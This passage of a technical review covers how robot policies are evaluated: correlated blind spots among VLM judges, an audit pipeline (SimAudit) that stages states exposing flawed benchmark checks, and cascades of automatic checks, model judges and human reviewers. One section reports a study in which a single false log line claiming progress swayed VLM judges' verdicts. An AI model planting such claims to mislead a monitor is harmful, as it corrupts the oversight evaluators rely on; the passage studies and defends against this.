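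Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of samples on which two models are both right or both wrong, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the share expected if the models were independent. A *k* of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means the models are right and wrong on exactly the same samples. For Gemini and Gemma on FailBench, *c*<sub>obs</sub> is about 0.713 and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is 0.625, so *k* is about 0.23.

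Goel and colleagues extended the measure to include the models' probabilities and to distinguish different wrong answers. They applied it to 130 language models, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes became. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty didn't explain the trend. If VLMs follow the same pattern, better judges will miss fewer failures, but a second judge will be less likely to catch the ones the first misses.

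Two newer papers express the loss as a number of effective judges. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, a standard formula is:

effective judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 among nine language models, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5 per cent of the total, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if the models were independent. About half of the wrong answers on those items were "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5 per cent of the data. This suggests that the errors came from a shared tendency to choose that label as well as from hard items. By the same formula, Gemini, Gemma and GPT-4o on FailBench would be equivalent to about 2.1 independent judges.

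*Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges, even when their verdict was unanimous. Using different model families or training seeds didn't eliminate the shared errors, though family made a noticeable difference on one dataset. In repeated samples of 100 comparisons, counting every vote as a separate observation produced a significant difference 79 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent when each comparison counted as one observation. A laboratory that pools the votes of ten judges to compare two policies could make the mistake of counting each vote separately.

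Asking one model repeatedly is an even weaker check. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), models followed paths through an image and reported a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of the same model both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence 42 to 74 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

These studies compare models with other models, and no known robot study compares the failures a judge misses with those its designers miss. Goel and colleagues cite earlier work in which image classifiers trained on more data made mistakes more like those of people. A VLM that learns from human descriptions may well overlook what people habitually leave out of them.

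Changing the model won't remove a shared blind spot if every available model has learned from the same descriptions. Goel and colleagues suggest that even a different architecture may not be enough. A physical measurement, such as the weight of soup left in the bowl, doesn't rely on anyone having described a spill. Reviewers with varied expertise can also help. Littlewood and colleagues argue that their reasoning supports using such reviewers, and someone who cleans kitchens for a living may object to things a robotics engineer wouldn't notice.

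### A judge can help without being independent

The usual reply to all this is that a judge only has to catch some of what the designers missed. The software experiments support it. Littlewood and colleagues describe one in which a second program masked about 70 per cent of the failures that the first would have caused alone. Knight and Leveson's own programs were, on average, about ten times more reliable in groups of three with a majority vote than singly, despite their shared faults. (Some groups did worse than some single programs, so the average is no guarantee for a particular system.)

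The answer is the same in the difficulty example, where one judge misses 26 failures in 100 and a second catches 9 of those 26. In the 2024 test by Guan and colleagues, GPT-4V didn't share all the blind spots of a check of the instruction alone. It caught most of the critical events that such a check would have missed, though people had already thought of those flaws.

The reply works for finding failures but not for estimating how many are left. In the example, one judge misses 260 of 1,000 failures and the pair misses 170, so the second judge catches a worthwhile 90 more. But a tester who assumed the two judges miss failures independently would expect only 68 to remain, and might release the robot on that basis.

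## Models that look for gaps in the written check

A second judge that watches the same videos tends to miss the same hard failures as the first. A model can also read the instruction and the check's code and look for gaps between them, such as the missing shake in the bottle task.

Researchers rarely measure such gaps. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods for scoring robot behaviour. Song and colleagues cite the survey's observation that papers report a scoring method's error rate far less often than the success rates it produces.

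Song and colleagues found the 61 defects they repaired through a systematic search for gaps. They built a pipeline called SimAudit and ran it on 142 tasks from the simulated benchmarks RoboTwin 2.0 (tasks for two-armed robots), RoboCasa365 (kitchen tasks) and RoboDojo.

### From code to a staged failure

SimAudit has four stages, which its developers call read, guess, stage and review.

**Read.** An agent, here a language model that can write and run programs, receives the instruction, the check's code and the loop that runs the evaluation. It also receives the benchmark's scripted expert, a program that performs the task correctly, if there is one. The agent first writes down what must be true of the scene when the task is done, using only the instruction. It then writes down what the check accepts, using only the code. This separation is meant to stop the code from influencing how the agent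 reads the instruction.

**Guess.** The agent proposes up to four states that the check might misjudge. For each one, it predicts the check's verdict, explains why a person would disagree and identifies the line of code responsible. In the task of placing an object on a stand, it proposed that the robot might:

- hold the object above the stand and never put it down
- receive the open command while its fingers are still closed
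- put the object down off-centre but within the tolerance
- push the stand along with the object

**Stage.** The agent writes a short program, called a probe, to produce each state in the unmodified simulator. Where possible, the probe uses the benchmark's robot motions, so the robot reaches the state as a policy might. It can also move an object directly and let it settle. If the probe fails or produces the wrong state, the agent can revise it. A proposal goes forward only if the real check gives the predicted verdict. One of these probes produced the state with the mouse still in the gripper, 21 cm above the stand.

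**Review.** The pipeline reruns each successful probe with cameras aimed at the objects involved. A separate VLM receives the instruction, the frames and the check's verdict at each frame, but not the code. It decides whether the frames show a real disagreement in a state that a robot could reach.

The review is necessary because a prediction about the code can be correct even if the scene doesn't match the agent's description. For example, a probe might place an object below the tabletop. Hiding the code keeps the reviewer from adopting the check's logic, but the reviewer still isn't fully independent, since two models can misread an instruction in the same way.

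This reviewer's task is easier than an open-ended judge's. The reviewer has a specific claim to confirm, the cameras point at the relevant objects, and the simulator has already determined the check's verdict.

### How many proposals survived

The agent proposed four states, the maximum, for each of the 142 tasks, or 568 in total, even though the pipeline confirmed no gaps in some tasks. GPT-4V also tended to find fault with clean videos, but SimAudit tests the agent's proposals. The check gave the predicted verdict in 183 cases, and 61 defects in 49 tasks remained after review and removal of duplicates.

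On RoboTwin, 91 proposals reached the review. The reviewer rejected 37 because the state existed only when a program put an object in place. It rejected another 19 because the frames contradicted the claim or the check had accepted a reasonable success, and 3 because the frames didn't show the claimed state. One of the remaining 32 was a repeat.

Two human annotators then looked at the instruction, frames and verdict for each of the 61 defects and confirmed them all. They also examined 50 randomly chosen candidates that the review had rejected and found no real defects. This is good evidence that the review didn't reject many real defects, though it may have rejected a few. If the roughly 120 rejected candidates had included five real defects, a sample of 50 would have missed all five about 7 per cent of the time.

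The audit cost an average of $0.78 in model calls and took 18 minutes per task. The total cost for all 142 tasks was about $111, or less than $2 per confirmed defect.

### Five causes, two directions

Song and colleagues assigned each defect one main cause.

| Cause | Defects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | 17 | The robot lifts a bottle without shaking it, and the check passes the run |
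| Proxy signal | 16 | A cup stands on its coaster, but the check fails the run because the last gripper command was 0.7 and the code requires more than 0.8 |
| Unstated requirement | 15 | The check rejects a digit 8 that is turned by half a circle, although it looks the same |
| Loose geometry | 10 | A straw across the rim of a cup counts as inside it |
| Transient success | 3 | A stack of blocks passes, then starts falling within 60 milliseconds |

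Forty of the defects let incomplete work pass and 21 made valid work fail, so faulty checks can make robots look either better or worse than they are. In RoboCasa365, 17 of the 18 defects let incomplete work pass, while in RoboDojo, 9 of the 12 made valid work fail. RoboTwin had 20 defects that let incomplete work pass and 11 that made valid work fail.

Some of the 40 defects are less serious than they sound. In ten RoboTwin defects, the check recorded a success while the robot was still holding the object. When the team let those probes continue with the gripper commanded to open, every object ended up in the right place. Because the benchmark ends the run as soon as the check records a success, its record can't show whether a policy would have let go, and so got credit slightly early, or would have stopped there without finishing the task.

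Even so, models found these errors, which benchmark authors had left in published checks. This is evidence against the strongest version of the worry about shared blind spots. Authors may miss such errors partly because they know what they meant. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, suggest that people who build benchmarks become attached to their own solution and assume that its unstated choices are obvious. A model that has only the instruction and the code can't fill in those choices from memory, as the author can.

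### What the repairs changed

A staged defect might never occur with a real policy, so Song and colleagues scored the same rollouts with the original and repaired checks.

| Benchmark | Tasks scored | Change in success rate, in points | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | All 50 | −2.7 to −3.9 | 3.1% to 5.6% |
| RoboCasa365 | 13 with known defects | 0 to −3.8 | 0% to 6.1% |
| RoboDojo | 11 with known defects | +0.9 to +9.1 | 0.9% to 9.1% |

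The largest figure is 9.1 per cent, for a RoboDojo policy called VPP. That is 10 of 110 runs, all on tasks where the audit had already found a defect, so the figure would probably be lower across the whole benchmark. The RoboTwin figures are a better guide to the effect on a full set of tasks.

The ranking of the policies stayed the same on all three benchmarks, but some results on individual tasks changed drastically. On "click bell", the original check could pass a gripper that stopped above the bell without touching it. With the repaired check, X-VLA's success rate fell from 95 to 20 per cent and π0.5's fell to zero, while LingBot-VA kept all its successes. Average scores would have given a developer little reason to suspect that X-VLA and π0.5 were failing at this task.

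### The instruction is still the standard

SimAudit searches for states that pass the check but don't satisfy the instruction (in *C* but not in *S*<sub>g</sub>), and for states that satisfy the instruction but fail the check (in *S*<sub>g</sub> but not in *C*). The scissors held out point first satisfy the instruction and pass the check, so they are not a mismatch the agent could find.

The repairs could make this kind of failure easier to miss. Song and colleagues remove every condition that the instruction doesn't mention, which is reasonable for the digit 8. But a benchmark author might require a bottle to stay upright because it is open and could spill. If the instruction only asked the robot to move the bottle, the same rule would delete that requirement as a defect. A safer repair would take the condition out of the success check and report it separately, as SafeVLA-Bench does with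 its tilt limit.

The four stages could use a careful person's expectations as the standard instead of the instruction. An agent could write down what that person would expect of the task, then look for states that pass the check but would bother them. No known study has tried this on robot benchmarks. It would still work only if the model thought of the relevant expectation and the simulator could produce the harm. For example, an agent couldn't stage spilled soup in a simulator without liquids.

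### How much the audit missed

The annotators' work shows that the defects SimAudit reported are real, but it doesn't measure what share of all defects SimAudit found. The 50 rejected candidates can't be used to estimate that share, because the sample leaves out any defect the agent never proposed. The limit of four proposals per task could also have excluded some defects.

A largely manual audit gives an idea of what else there is to find. In *Faster and Better?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied methods that speed up a robot policy by approximating its calculations. On some tasks, the faster versions scored higher than the original policy, which was suspicious because an approximation adds no new ability. The team plotted the paths of objects and grippers against the region that each check accepts, and watched videos only where the plots suggested a problem. Across seven benchmarks,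 they found 22 bugs and four broader design limitations.

A RoboTwin task requires the robot to pick up bottles and drop them in a bin. One audit of the short program that checks this task found that it recorded a success when a faster policy knocked a bottle off the table without grasping it and the bottle rolled into the accepted region. In another audit, Song and colleagues describe a different gap in the program, which can also record a success while the gripper is still holding the bottle.

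The manual audit also found problems outside the check. In some LIBERO-PRO tasks, the policy received an outdated instruction, such as one to turn a stove on when the check required it to be off. Correcting the instructions in one group of tasks raised the original policy's success rate from 0.4 to 53.2 per cent. In a RoboTwin task, the simulated hammer weighed 1 gram. When Chen and colleagues changed its mass to 600 grams, the original policy's success rate fell from 79 to 27 per cent. Comparing the intended instruction with the check wouldn't reveal either problem.

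Two studies of software benchmarks, which test language models on tasks such as programming and data analysis, estimated the share of defects that an audit finds. In one of them, Tu and colleagues used 50 bioinformatics tasks that experts had reviewed independently. The experts' revisions covered 24 separate issues. The best of five models matched 13 of them exactly, and the five together matched 20. The models also found an issue the experts hadn't flagged, a reference solution that silently dropped two samples the instruction never mentioned.

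In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) report that their tool found 14 of the 21 issues that a benchmark's maintainers had fixed without seeing the tool's findings. They also ran the tool on a wider set of benchmarks, with and without recordings of earlier attempts. Without the recordings, it flagged only about half of the major issues it flagged with them.

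Neither study included robots, so SimAudit could do better or worse. The second result does suggest that giving the agent recordings of real policies as well as the code would be an easy improvement. The rolling bottle would be hard to think of from the code alone but is obvious in a plot of the bottle's path.

### Sorting failures that are already known

Gupta and colleagues also use recordings to group failed runs into types. They give their method the time of each failure, and it keeps frames from before and after that time only if they differ enough from the last one kept. Gemini 2.5 Pro then explains the likely cause.

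A second model, OpenAI's o4-mini, sorts the explanations into groups. The result can depend on the wording of the prompt, so the model sorts them several times with different prompts and merges the results into one list. It then assigns each run to one or more groups, or marks it as an outlier if it fits none.

The team tested the method on kitchen failures that experts had already explained and sorted into eight categories. A language model compared Gemini's explanations with the experts' and judged that they agreed in 76 per cent of the simulated runs and 57 per cent of the real ones. Gemini also received the robot's action plan, which made it easier to tell a bad plan from a clumsy movement.

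To compare the groups with the expert categories, o4-mini scored the similarity *S*<sub>ij</sub> between each discovered group *i* and each expert category *j*, from 0 to 1. With *L* groups and *N* categories, the two main measures are:

coverage = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>j</sub> max<sub>i</sub> *S*<sub>ij</sub>

precision = (1/*L*) Σ<sub>i</sub> max<sub>j</sub> *S*<sub>ij</sub>

Coverage takes the best match for each expert category, and precision takes the best match for each discovered group. The method scored 1.00 for coverage and 0.92 for precision.

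These scores are weaker evidence than they appear. The same model created the groups and judged their similarity to the experts' categories. The scoring was also lenient. An older sorting method scored 0.875 on both measures with group labels as vague as "Robot planning failures" and "Robot task failures", which Gupta and colleagues criticise as broad and overlapping.

Precision also falls when the method finds a kind of failure the experts had not considered. If eight groups matched the experts' categories perfectly and a ninth was new, the ninth would have a similarity near 0, and precision would fall to about 0.89. High scores therefore show only that the method can recover what experts already knew.

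The evidence that the groups are useful is better. For an office navigation robot, the groups included collisions with thin protruding objects and blank walls. When the team collected extra training examples in places with those features, the failure rate fell from 46 to 18 per cent. The same number of examples from all over the building reduced it only to 34 per cent.

But in that experiment, a failure meant a collision. The method could find that glass doors cause collisions without anyone listing glass doors, because something else had already identified the collisions. If a check passes a run in which the robot spills soup, that run never enters the set of failures. Even the outliers, which may include new kinds of failure, come only from runs already marked as failed.

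### Turning a find into a permanent check

Once a person has confirmed a find, an engineer can often write a predicate for it. Chen and colleagues did this for the rolling bottle by requiring the gripper to have held the bottle directly above the accepted region at some point during the 250 milliseconds before the bottle enters that region. They arrived at this window by measuring how long a bottle takes to fall into the bin from near the table's edge.

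With this condition, the original policy's success rate stayed at 24 per cent, while the rates for the three faster versions fell from 26–28 per cent to 22 per cent. The faster versions had appeared better than the original but now scored slightly worse.

The engineer should also save the state or run that exposed the problem as a regression case, a test that developers repeat whenever they change the code. Song and colleagues keep the states behind all 61 defects for this purpose. To check that the repairs hadn't made the tasks too strict, they also ran the repaired checks on 1,233 successful runs by the scripted experts, and every run passed.

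The expert runs are a limited test because a scripted expert usually does a task in one way, while a policy may do it differently. This difference is also why the team built SimAudit. The 21 saved cases in which the original checks rejected valid work partly address this limitation, because they include some of those other ways of doing a task.

The new predicate is as cheap and repeatable as any other written check, so developers don't have to ask a model about the same problem each time. They can also apply it to past runs if the old logs contain the necessary variables. (The logs may be too short, because many benchmarks stop recording at the first success. Song and colleagues had to let the policies continue past that point.)

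Finding and fixing one gap can also improve the checks for several tasks, because many RoboCasa365 checks use the same few functions to decide whether an object is in place. Those functions test only contact and horizontal distance, so fruit beside an overturned colander counts as inside it, and an upside-down mug under a coffee machine's spout counts as ready for coffee.

Some failures that a judge finds can't be written as predicates because no variable records them. If a judge notices soup on a real kitchen floor, the engineer can have a VLM answer the closed question "Is there liquid on the floor?" after each run. The engineer can also keep the video to test whether the VLM answers correctly. This is less reliable than a predicate, but it means later runs are checked for spills.

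Each addition covers the failure that prompted it and perhaps others with the same cause. A robot that knocks a glass off the table with its elbow still passes the repaired bottle check if it then holds the bottle above the bin and lets go. The regression cases don't catch this, because they contain only failures someone has already found.

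## Combining cheap checks, model judges and people

A person or a model has to look at the recording to catch a robot that knocks a glass off the table and then puts its bottle in the bin correctly. People can't watch every run, so the usual compromise is a cascade of increasingly expensive checks, in which each check decides which runs go on to the next.

### Four stages

A cascade for finding unspecified failures could look like this:

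| Stage | Receives | Decides | Cost per run | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written checks | Logged state | Whether each condition held | Almost nothing | All passes and a sample of the fails |
| Open-ended judge | Frames and instruction | Whether anything looks wrong, and what | Cents and seconds | Runs with at least one critique |
| Grounding | One critique, the frames around the event, the log | Whether the event happened | Cents or less | Critiques that it confirms or can't settle |
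| Person | The recording, then the critique | Whether the event counts as a failure | Minutes of work | Real failures, to whoever writes the checks |

Saurabh and colleagues measured a cost of $0.03 per run, so judging 8,000 runs would cost about $240. A person who spent two minutes on each would need 267 hours, more than six weeks of full-time work.

The most important choice, in the first row, is which runs to send to the judge. They have to include runs that passed every predicate, because a run whose only failure is unspecified will be one of them. Several of the systems in earlier sections send the judge only runs that failed a predicate, so that it can explain what went wrong, and they would miss such a run. Judging the passes too costs more, and most of them are fine.

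Skipping part of a video can also hide failures. Jeon and colleagues didn't score the second half of a video if GPT-4o had already judged the first half a success. That makes sense when the score measures progress on a named task, but a cascade that did the same would miss a cup that the robot knocks over after finishing the task.

Runs that fail a check are still worth sampling. Some are good runs that a strict check rejected, such as the one where the stapler was turned by 5 degrees. Others fail for a known reason but also contain a harm that nobody has listed.

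### What to keep from the judge

The evidence suggests not telling the judge that the predicates passed a run. In *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, Zhao and Yang (2026) showed three recent models short clips and asked whether the robot was moving towards its goal or away from it. They then told the models, in one line of invented log text, that the robot was making progress.

Their main comparison uses clips in which the robot was getting further from finishing its task and the model had judged the motion correctly both forwards and in reverse. The false line changed GPT-6.1 Sol's verdict to "progress" in 32 of 91 clips, while a neutral line about how the camera had recorded the frames never did. For Qwen3.7 Flash, the false line changed the verdict in 17 of 74 clips and the neutral line in 3. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the false line changed it in 16 of 95 clips and the neutral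 line in 7. The effect on Gemini almost disappeared on the 56 clips that all three models had judged correctly in both directions.

Claims that the whole task was complete had a larger effect on Qwen but no detectable effect on Gemini. Zhao and Yang tried up to eight such claims per clip and kept the first one that produced a wrong verdict. When they called Qwen a second time with that claim, it gave the wrong verdict again in 37 of 73 clips, compared with 7 for unrelated lines chosen in the same way.

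That experiment did not use verdicts from a real predicate, and the models saw the frames at low detail. But "all checks passed" is a similar statement, and it would accompany every run that passed the checks, which is where the hidden failures are. A warning that the log might be wrong reduced GPT's flipped verdicts from 32 to 1. It also made Gemini stop responding to correct logs, so a team that warns its judge gains little from including the log.

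The grounding stage needs the log, but it can use measurements such as "the gripper was fully closed at 4.2 seconds", which are safer than conclusions such as "the grasp succeeded". Some false critiques can be caught without a second model. For example, a simulator's log would show no contact force for the grasps in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* that never happened.

*Know Your Body* (2026) describes a robot controller with a separate evidence reviewer of similar design. The reviewer receives observations and a record of what the robot executed, but not the planner's strategy or its account of why the attempt succeeded. It has to cite specific evidence for its verdict, and it can't pass a run on an unclear or blocked view. It is also told that a gripper reading alone doesn't prove that the robot is holding an object or has let go of it.

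That rule suits a reviewer that certifies success. A stage that confirms critiques has to reverse the burden of proof and keep a critique unless the evidence refutes it. If the arm blocks the camera when the bowl may have tipped, the stage should keep the critique and send it to a person, because deleting it would count the attempt as a pass when the camera couldn't show what happened.

### Ten thousand rollouts

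Suppose a laboratory runs a policy 10,000 times, and 8,000 runs pass the predicates. Of those, 160 contain a failure nobody specified, though the laboratory doesn't know how many do.

If the judge sees only the 2,000 fails, it finds none of the 160. Suppose instead that it sees the 8,000 passes, catches 60 per cent of the hidden failures and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of the clean runs:

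- It flags 0.6 × 160 = 96 runs with a real failure.
- It flags 0.1 × 7,840 = 784 clean runs.
- Of its 880 flags, 96 are real, or 11 per cent.
- The other 64 failures stay among the 7,120 runs that it didn't flag.

A person would have to review 880 flagged runs to find 96 failures, which would take 29 hours at two minutes each. A grounding stage that keeps 90 per cent of the real flags and 10 per cent of the false ones would pass on about 86 real flags and 78 false ones. The person would then review about 165 runs in five and a half hours, and roughly half of them would contain a real failure. The grounding stage would also discard about 10 real failures that the judge had found.

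Each stage in this sequence can only remove runs, so the recalls multiply. Here the combined recall is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, before counting the person's mistakes. Adding a fifth stage would shorten the queue again and lose a few more failures.

The picture changes when hidden failures are ten times rarer, with the judge and the grounding stage working exactly as before:

| | 160 hidden failures | 16 hidden failures |
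|---|---|---|
| Real flags from the judge | 96 | 10 |
| False flags from the judge | 784 | 798 |
| Share of flags that are real | 11% | 1.2% |
| Real flags after grounding | 86 | 9 |
| False flags after grounding | 78 | 80 |
| Share that are real after grounding | 52% | 10% |
| Failures that no person reviews | 74 | 7 |

The judge flags almost as many runs as before, because nearly all the runs it flags are clean. Without grounding, a person would have to watch 84 flagged runs for each failure found, compared with about ten with grounding. The cascade therefore depends more on grounding when failures are rarer.

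The rates in this example are assumptions, and the false-alarm rate may be too low. In the 2024 test, GPT-4V wrongly flagged 94 per cent of clean videos, a rate that would produce about 7,370 false flags here. The assumed 90 per cent for real flags is close to GPT-4V's result in that test when people did the grounding, and software might lose more real flags.

### Rarer failures can be harder ones

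The second column also assumes that the judge's recall stays at 60 per cent. Recall may fall, because a policy that improves tends to lose its obvious failures first. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that ran the 2024 test, measured this in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, using a simulated arm that had to put a cube in a tray.

One failure was a hover, in which the arm moves the cube to the tray but never lets go. The gap beneath the cube is easy to see when the cube is above the tray's rim, but a low camera in front can't show it when the cube is below the rim. In a separate test, the same VLM passed none of 160 hovers above the rim and 148 of 160 below it.

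The team then trained the controller on successes that the simulator had confirmed, so the VLM had no influence on what the controller learned. They compared it with an untrained version over 20 repetitions:

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Runs that ended in a hover | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Hovers that the VLM passed | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Runs with a hover that the VLM passed | 5.0% | 0.9% |

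The trained controller is better, and fewer bad runs go undetected in total. But the VLM now misses half of the remaining hovers, because more of them are below the rim. Part of this shift also appeared when the team refitted the controller on all its attempts, good and bad, so learning from successes isn't the whole cause. If recall in the rarer case above fell in the same proportion, it would drop from 60 to about 44 per cent, and the judge would catch 7 of the 16 failures instead of 10.

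This result comes from one task, one camera and one simple controller, and only 175 hovers remained after training. However, *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports a similar pattern in cascades where a small language model answers maths questions and a second model checks the answers. As larger, better models replaced the small one, the share of wrong answers that the same checker accepted rose from 12 to 55 per cent.

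A stronger checker, tested on harder problems, accepted only about 5 per cent of the wrong answers. But it rejected 46 per cent of all answers when only 39 per cent were wrong, and each rejection triggered a call to an expensive model.

Rajput and colleagues also repeatedly trained the small model on corrections of answers the checker rejected, which made the model worse. The checker's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3 per cent throughout, while the true rate ranged from 14 to 32 per cent. They ran the training only once, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

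A robotics team could mislead itself in the same way by charting confirmed flags per batch. In the first example, the chart would show 86 failures in 8,000 passes. If the judge's recall fell by half, the chart would show 43, which would look like progress.

### Systems that combine detectors

Several systems combine VLMs with detectors that need little compute, mostly to stop a robot while it is failing. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes an early one, Sentinel, designed around two kinds of failure, in which a policy either behaves erratically or steadily does the wrong thing.

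For erratic behaviour they use a statistic called STAC. The policies in question plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again, so each plan overlaps in time with the next one. A policy that knows what it is doing should plan roughly the same movements for the shared period. STAC samples many possible plans at each step, measures the statistical distance *D* between the two sets over the overlap, and adds up the distances as the run proceeds:

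η = *D*(plan 1, plan 2) + *D*(plan 2, plan 3) + …

Sentinel raises an alarm when η exceeds a threshold. The team set this threshold at the 95th percentile of η across 50 successful simulated runs, so about one successful run in twenty would trigger an alarm.

A robot can put an object in the wrong place while its plans stay consistent and η stays low. Sentinel uses a VLM for those cases and gives it the video so far, the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is too slow to prevent a collision but acceptable for a robot that has stalled.

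The two detectors run in parallel and either can raise the alarm, so each can catch failures the other misses. Detectors run in sequence can lose failures at each stage. On steady failures, STAC alone caught 44 per cent and the pair caught 93 per cent. Overall, Agia and colleagues report that the pair detects 18 per cent more failures than either detector alone.

Using both detectors also produces more false alarms than using either alone. On a box-closing task, STAC raised false alarms in 6 per cent of successful runs, the VLM in 9 per cent, and the two together in 13 per cent. On a real robot that pushed a chair, Sentinel caught all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs, which is encouraging, but the test was very small.

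STAC doesn't work well on every newer policy. *SAFE* (2025) tested it on larger vision-language-action models and measured its performance by AUROC, where guessing scores 50 per cent. On tasks held back from training, STAC scored 85 per cent for the policy π0-FAST but 48 per cent for π0 on the same benchmark. The paper's own detector is a small network trained on the policy's internal activity in labelled successes and failures. On held-back tasks, it averaged 78 per cent across all the policies, compared with 74 per cent for the best method based purely on novelty.

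Such signals take little extra computation because the policy has already computed most of what they need. Wan and colleagues write in their survey that signals from closer to the model under test take less computation and arrive earlier, but it is harder to show that they reflect how well the robot did the task.

Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, put their two detectors in sequence. Their system, FIDeL, works as follows:

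1. It divides each frame of the expert demonstrations into patches and stores the average appearance of each patch at each moment, with the usual variation.
2. It compares each new frame with the stored moments and finds the closest match, so a robot that is merely slower than the expert doesn't look abnormal.
3. It counts the patches that differ from that match by more than a calibrated limit. If too many do, it flags the frame.
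4. For a flagged frame only, a VLM receives the task, the matching demonstration frame, the new frame and a heat map of the differences. It decides whether the change is harmless or a failure.

The first three steps don't need a list of failures. A spilled cup makes the scene look different from every demonstration, but so does a person walking past in the background, so the VLM has to distinguish failures from harmless changes. With the VLM, the system flagged 85.8 per cent of failure frames and correctly left 74.8 per cent of the other frames unflagged.

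Those rates are for single frames, and a run contains many, so the share of clean runs with at least one false alarm could be much higher than 25 per cent. The VLM also dismissed a few real failures, and it can't catch a failure in a frame that the first filter passed as normal. Rolland and colleagues point out that the filter may miss errors of order, such as pressing the right buttons in the wrong sequence, because every frame looks familiar.

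*RoboLineage* (2026) comes closest to the four stages above, though its purpose is to decide which runs are good enough to train on. Fixed rules check the files and apply set limits. A VLM labels occasional snapshots while the robot works, and then a stricter review covers the whole run, especially the final state. Ambiguous runs go to an operator.

Its developers compared it with a single VLM that watched the video directly. They tested both on 500 rollouts from 25 tasks, and experts had rejected 194 of these rollouts. The single VLM let 16.0 per cent of the rejected rollouts (about 31) into the training set, and the full system let in 2.1 per cent (about 4). Leaving out the snapshots raised the full system's rate to 7.2 per cent, and leaving out the later review raised it to 9.8 per cent, so both reviews contributed. These results are from before any operator stepped in.

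### How new the failures were

Agia and colleagues describe their target as unknown failures, and they set their threshold without any examples of failure. But they chose the disturbances themselves (objects of unusual size or in unusual positions), and they defined failure as not completing the named task, so a robot that closed the box but broke a glass would have counted as a success.

The SAFE detector was tested on new tasks, but its training labels also recorded only whether the robot completed the task. RoboLineage uses a written description of each task that lists the success criteria and the events that need a closer look.

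Of the four tests, FIDeL's had the best chance of including an unexpected failure. For most of its data, people controlled the arm remotely and produced both the failures and the harmless oddities. A trained policy controlled the arm only in the soldering task, where it caused failures such as a dropped iron. Even there, Rolland and colleagues decided which frames showed a failure. If the policy did something harmful that they didn't recognise, those frames count as normal, and a detector that flagged them would lose points. None of the four tests includes a count of the failures that a system found but its designers had neither defined nor labelled.

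### Which runs a person should see

A person can review only a small part of 10,000 runs, so something has to choose.

**Judge confidence** is the easiest rule to apply, because the model has already produced the number. It works only if confidence is lower when the model is wrong, but the models in VISOR gave near-certain scores whether they were right or wrong. Choosing a threshold is also hard. *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (2026) tried six confidence rules on VLM judges, though not on robot videos. In all 60 tests on one dataset, a mixture of rules could meet an error target that no single rule could. The deeper problem is that confidence doesn't drop when a judge fails to detect something, such as the soup.

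**Disagreement between judges** is a better way to choose runs for human review when the judges make different errors, but it can select too many. In VISOR's "move near" task, GPT-4.1 was so much stricter than Gemini that the two must have disagreed on at least 48 per cent of the good runs and 52 per cent of the failed ones, so a person would have to watch at least about half of all the runs. The method also can't flag failures that both models miss, because the models agree on those runs.

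RoboLineage keeps the review queue short by sending a run to a person only when the snapshots and the later review differ severely about the stage of the task and the later review has low confidence. The rule misses mistakes that both labels share and confident mistakes in the later review.

A **novelty** check can flag a spill that no one has described, which makes it the most promising automatic rule for finding unspecified failures. But it can also flag behavior that is unfamiliar and not wrong. When Agia and colleagues changed the size of the boxes, three detectors based on how familiar the images looked raised an alarm on every successful run. A novelty check can also miss failures that look familiar, and this error is harder to notice. If the people who gave the demonstrations always handed over scissors point first, a robot that does the same will look normal.

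Ranking by **severity** puts the most harmful runs first, which is sensible when time is short. But if the severity score comes from the judge's critique, a harm that the judge missed gets no score. A team can avoid this by setting priorities by task before any run, for instance by reviewing more of the runs that involve knives, hot liquids or people. The priorities then depend on someone's idea of what is dangerous, and might leave out hazards such as a blocked air vent.

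**Random choice** gives every run the same chance of selection, regardless of the check results or what the judges and designers think of it, but it is a poor way to find failures. In the example, about 74 failures remain after grounding among the 7,835 runs that no one has reviewed. A random 300 of those runs would contain about three failures, while the 165 flagged runs contained 86. With 16 hidden failures at the start, a random 300 would probably contain none.

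Random choice is useful because those three failures could be of any kind, including kinds that every other rule misses. The same sample also provides a starting point for estimating how many failures remain. A team should set aside part of its reviewing time for random runs before the flags arrive, because a judge with many false alarms can take up all the time available. The team can still sample dangerous tasks more heavily, as long as every task keeps some chance of selection and the team records those chances.

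### What reviewers miss

The person at the end of the cascade also makes mistakes. Watching robot videos is dull, and people searching for something rare, such as a weapon in baggage scans, tend to miss a larger share of it than when it is common. In the example, about half of the flagged runs that reach the reviewer contain a failure, compared with only about one in a hundred of the random ones. The reviewer's attention is therefore most likely to lapse on the random runs, where no one else can still catch a failure.

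False flags wear reviewers down in a different way. In the rarer case, nine of every ten flagged runs are clean even after grounding, and a reviewer who has dismissed nine critiques in a row may dismiss the tenth with little thought. Shorter sessions would help. The team could also mix in a few unmarked old recordings of known failures to check whether the reviewer still catches them.

The judge's verdict can also steer the reviewer. A reviewer who reads "the gripper struck the pot" will look at the pot and might miss a problem on the floor, while one who reads "no problems found" may look less carefully everywhere. Even if the runs are unlabeled, a reviewer who knows that the random runs all passed effectively knows their verdict.

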